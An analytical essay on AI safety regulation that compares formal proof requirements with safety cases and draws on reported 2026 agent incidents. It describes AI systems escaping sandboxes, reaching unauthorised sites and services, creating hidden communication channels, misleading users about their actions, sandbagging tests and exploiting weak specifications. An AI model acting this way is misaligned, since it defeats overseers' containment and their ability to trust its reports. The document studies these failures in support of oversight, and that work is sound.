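Cryptography is the best analogy for a proof requirement because it deals with intelligent opponents. RESI recalls that people once invented codes, broke them and patched them. The field changed when researchers found precise definitions of security. In one that Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length and receives the encrypted form of one, picked by a coin toss. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

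$$\Pr[\text{the attacker names the right message}] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. The definition doesn't mention what the messages mean or what harm a reader could do with them. It covers all such harm by requiring that the attacker learn practically nothing.

A similar definition could work for a contained agent, requiring that nothing it does can affect the outside world except through one stated channel. But when an AI gives advice, helpful and harmful advice reach the user through the same channel, so a rule that blocked all influence would also block the helpful advice. Cryptographers also design their schemes to be provable, while training produces networks that nobody designed in detail. RESI hopes to find unexpected definitions for AI, as cryptographers did for secrecy. That is a reasonable bet for a research institute, but regulators can't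 enforce such definitions until someone finds them.

### Safety cases

Developers have begun to offer a different kind of evidence, the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also stresses that the argument must be defensible and that it concerns deployment in a particular context.

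A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones. For example, a developer might claim that a training run will not damage any outside computer. The developer could argue that the agents have no connection to the internet, that a monitor would notice if they found one, and that staff would then stop the run in time. Each of these claims would need evidence, such as attempted break-outs for the first and timed drills for the last. The evidence could also include a proof about the network filter, so a safety case can use formal verification without relying on it for every claim.

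Anthropic sketched such arguments in 2024 for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to underperform on tests deliberately, so that its developer could no longer argue it was too weak to be dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

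Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, responds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he does not know whether OpenAI's plan would be enough, but that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice.

The main weakness of a safety case is that someone has to judge it. At OpenAI, its own advisory group may review decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Two experts can read the same safety case and disagree, whereas a proof checker returns the same result no matter who runs it.

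Safety cases can also overstate the benefit of several layers by multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's news summary, lists both escaping sandboxes and evading monitoring among the behaviours that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, so a reviewer cannot assume that the layers' failures are independent.

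### What verified safeguards could have stopped in 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 help show where proofs would be useful. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September, according to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed containment failures. OpenAI also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had performed worse than its predecessor in two areas. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

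The table describes what a verified container or permission system could have done. Public accounts give few technical details, so the answers depend on the conditions stated.

| Failure | Could a verified safeguard have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| An agent in training slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | Yes, if the specification covered every outgoing channel |
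| An automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it | Probably, if the hardware worked as the proof assumed |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics without authorisation | Yes, if the agent's permissions excluded the site or the portal had verified access controls |
| Agents created unauthorised channels to communicate with one another | Partly, since agents might still signal through timing or shared resources |
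| GPT-6.1 Astra used outside tools without asking | Yes, for any tool that needs a user's approval |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misled users about its actions | No, though a tamper-proof log could expose some false claims |

Most of these failures involve access, which engineers can specify, so they are good evidence for requiring verified containers, permission systems and off-switches. Dalrymple and colleagues list remote kill switches and provable cybersecurity among the partial successes that might be feasible even if their larger plan fails. The incidents are much weaker evidence for requiring a proof about a model's behaviour as a whole, since a container could not have made GPT-6.1 Astra honest.

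OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in virtual machines, and has its strongest models try to break out. Proving the sandbox's software correct would make it more reliable but would not replace the other safeguards, because correct software can still run with the wrong settings or on faulty hardware.

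These measures also indicate the overhead of a safeguard without proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation being monitored. The stricter security also required substantial engineering work and delayed research. Unlike the hundredfold overhead of some readable models, an extra 20 per cent would still allow a company to compete.

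### Rivals who ignore the rule

A company that follows an expensive rule can lose to a competitor that does not. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities in November 2026, citing the competitive disadvantage of the company's own pause in September. Under their proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models above each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models.

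InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek) points out that OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence leaves open how anyone would enforce them. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's own figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

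Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in proofs because parties that distrust one another can each check them, much as inspections helped countries to ratify nuclear treaties. But a valid proof about one system does not show whether a rival is secretly running another. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips would address this by running only programs that come with proofs. Millions of existing chips make no such check, so the plan would take effect only as owners replaced those chips or governments took control of them.

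Voluntary cooperation has been unreliable. Fladgate reports that Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Safety Institute for testing before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that laboratories can coordinate on safety, but the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Competition is a problem for any costly safety rule, including one that requires safety cases, so it is a reason to keep costs low and enforcement strong rather than to reject proof requirements.

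### The networks that write the proofs

A ban on unproved models could also remove the tools that developers need to comply with it. The best provers described earlier are general language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody can prove much about their weights. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on such networks, but the chips it proposes would not run any program without a proof, including a neural network.

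Lawmakers could vary what developers must prove according to what the model does. For example, a network that only writes proofs could run inside a verified container that releases nothing except a finished program and its proof. Developers would then have to prove that the container is secure, which is feasible, rather than that the network is safe. They would still need to limit hidden messages in the released programs.

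A simple exemption for internal research would be a mistake, because a rule that covered only finished products would have missed two incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another agent reached the public chatbot during training. A strict ban on selling general models would leave today's provers available for research but might delay their successors, because sales help pay for better models.

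### Narrow proofs and broad claims

If the law rewards companies for having a proof, they have a reason to prove whatever is easiest. For example, a company with a verified sandbox could advertise its assistant as "provably safe", although the sandbox does not stop the assistant from giving bad advice. Language models that Tan trained on programming tasks similarly learned to exploit weak specifications.

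Tegmark and Omohundro's standard example of provable hardware is a lock that opens only with the correct key. They also write that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000". A lock with that code could have met the specification while giving almost no protection.

A specification that suits one setting may also be too weak for another. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Regulators should therefore write or approve the specification for each setting and continue to require tests of everything the proof does not cover.

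### What the law requires

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a risk curve, which states how often people will tolerate accidents of each size. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants have used the formula

$$F(N) \le \frac{10^{-3}}{N^2},$$

where $F(N)$ is the number of accidents per year that kill at least $N$ people. An accident with ten deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 deaths no more than once in ten million years.

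None of the main AI laws and proposals discussed below sets such a limit. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a yearly framework on how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these partly by size, as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it does not state an acceptable probability. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should estimate risks but can do so in numbers or in words. OpenAI (2026) published a single framework in May to explain how its existing practices match both sets of rules, and it did not have to prove anything about its models to do so.

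Proposals from the second half of 2026 were stricter about who must act than about what form the evidence must take. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. California's governor ordered a working group to recommend stronger laws and to advance the creation of a "kill switch" for rogue models. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended that high-risk systems require approval before use. OpenAI's proposed limits include a perplexity figure, which measures how capable a model is rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

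Legislators could start by requiring proofs for the parts that engineers already know how to specify, such as containers, access controls and off-switches for the most capable models. For the model's own behaviour, the strongest requirement that developers could meet today is probably a safety case reviewed by independent experts. Legislators could add proof requirements as researchers find usable specifications. This approach would leave society exposed to deception and harmful advice for longer than Tegmark and Omohundro would accept, but a proof requirement for model behaviour could remove those dangers only by keeping the models out of use.

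### Evidence that would change minds

Supporters of a general proof requirement would have reason to reconsider if another method could reliably predict rare failures. Independent testers could plant hidden faults in frontier-sized models and see whether researchers using a theory of deep learning or an interpretability tool could estimate the failure rates correctly without knowing what the testers had planted. The method would have to keep working as models became more capable. Supporters would also have reason to reconsider if years of work with AI assistance produced no accepted definition of harm for advice or persuasion. A proof requirement for general assistants would then amount to a ban, and supporters would have to defend it as one.

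To convince sceptics, a demonstration would have to put a frontier model behind a verifier, give it paid work in domains less tidy than power grids, and compare it with the same model running without the verifier. If skilled attackers could not cause the specified harms, and the system kept most of its usefulness while costs rose by closer to 20 per cent than a hundredfold, it would be hard to argue that safe-by-design methods cover too little. Results at several model sizes would also have to show that the performance gap did not widen as models grew.

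Developers who prefer safety cases should say in advance what evidence would count against relying on them. One test is to give the same case to several independent panels and see whether they reach the same verdict. Disagreement would be a failure, and an incident that an approved case had ruled out would be a more serious one. A single failure might expose a mistake that reviewers could correct, but repeated failures would mean that reviewers could not tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one.
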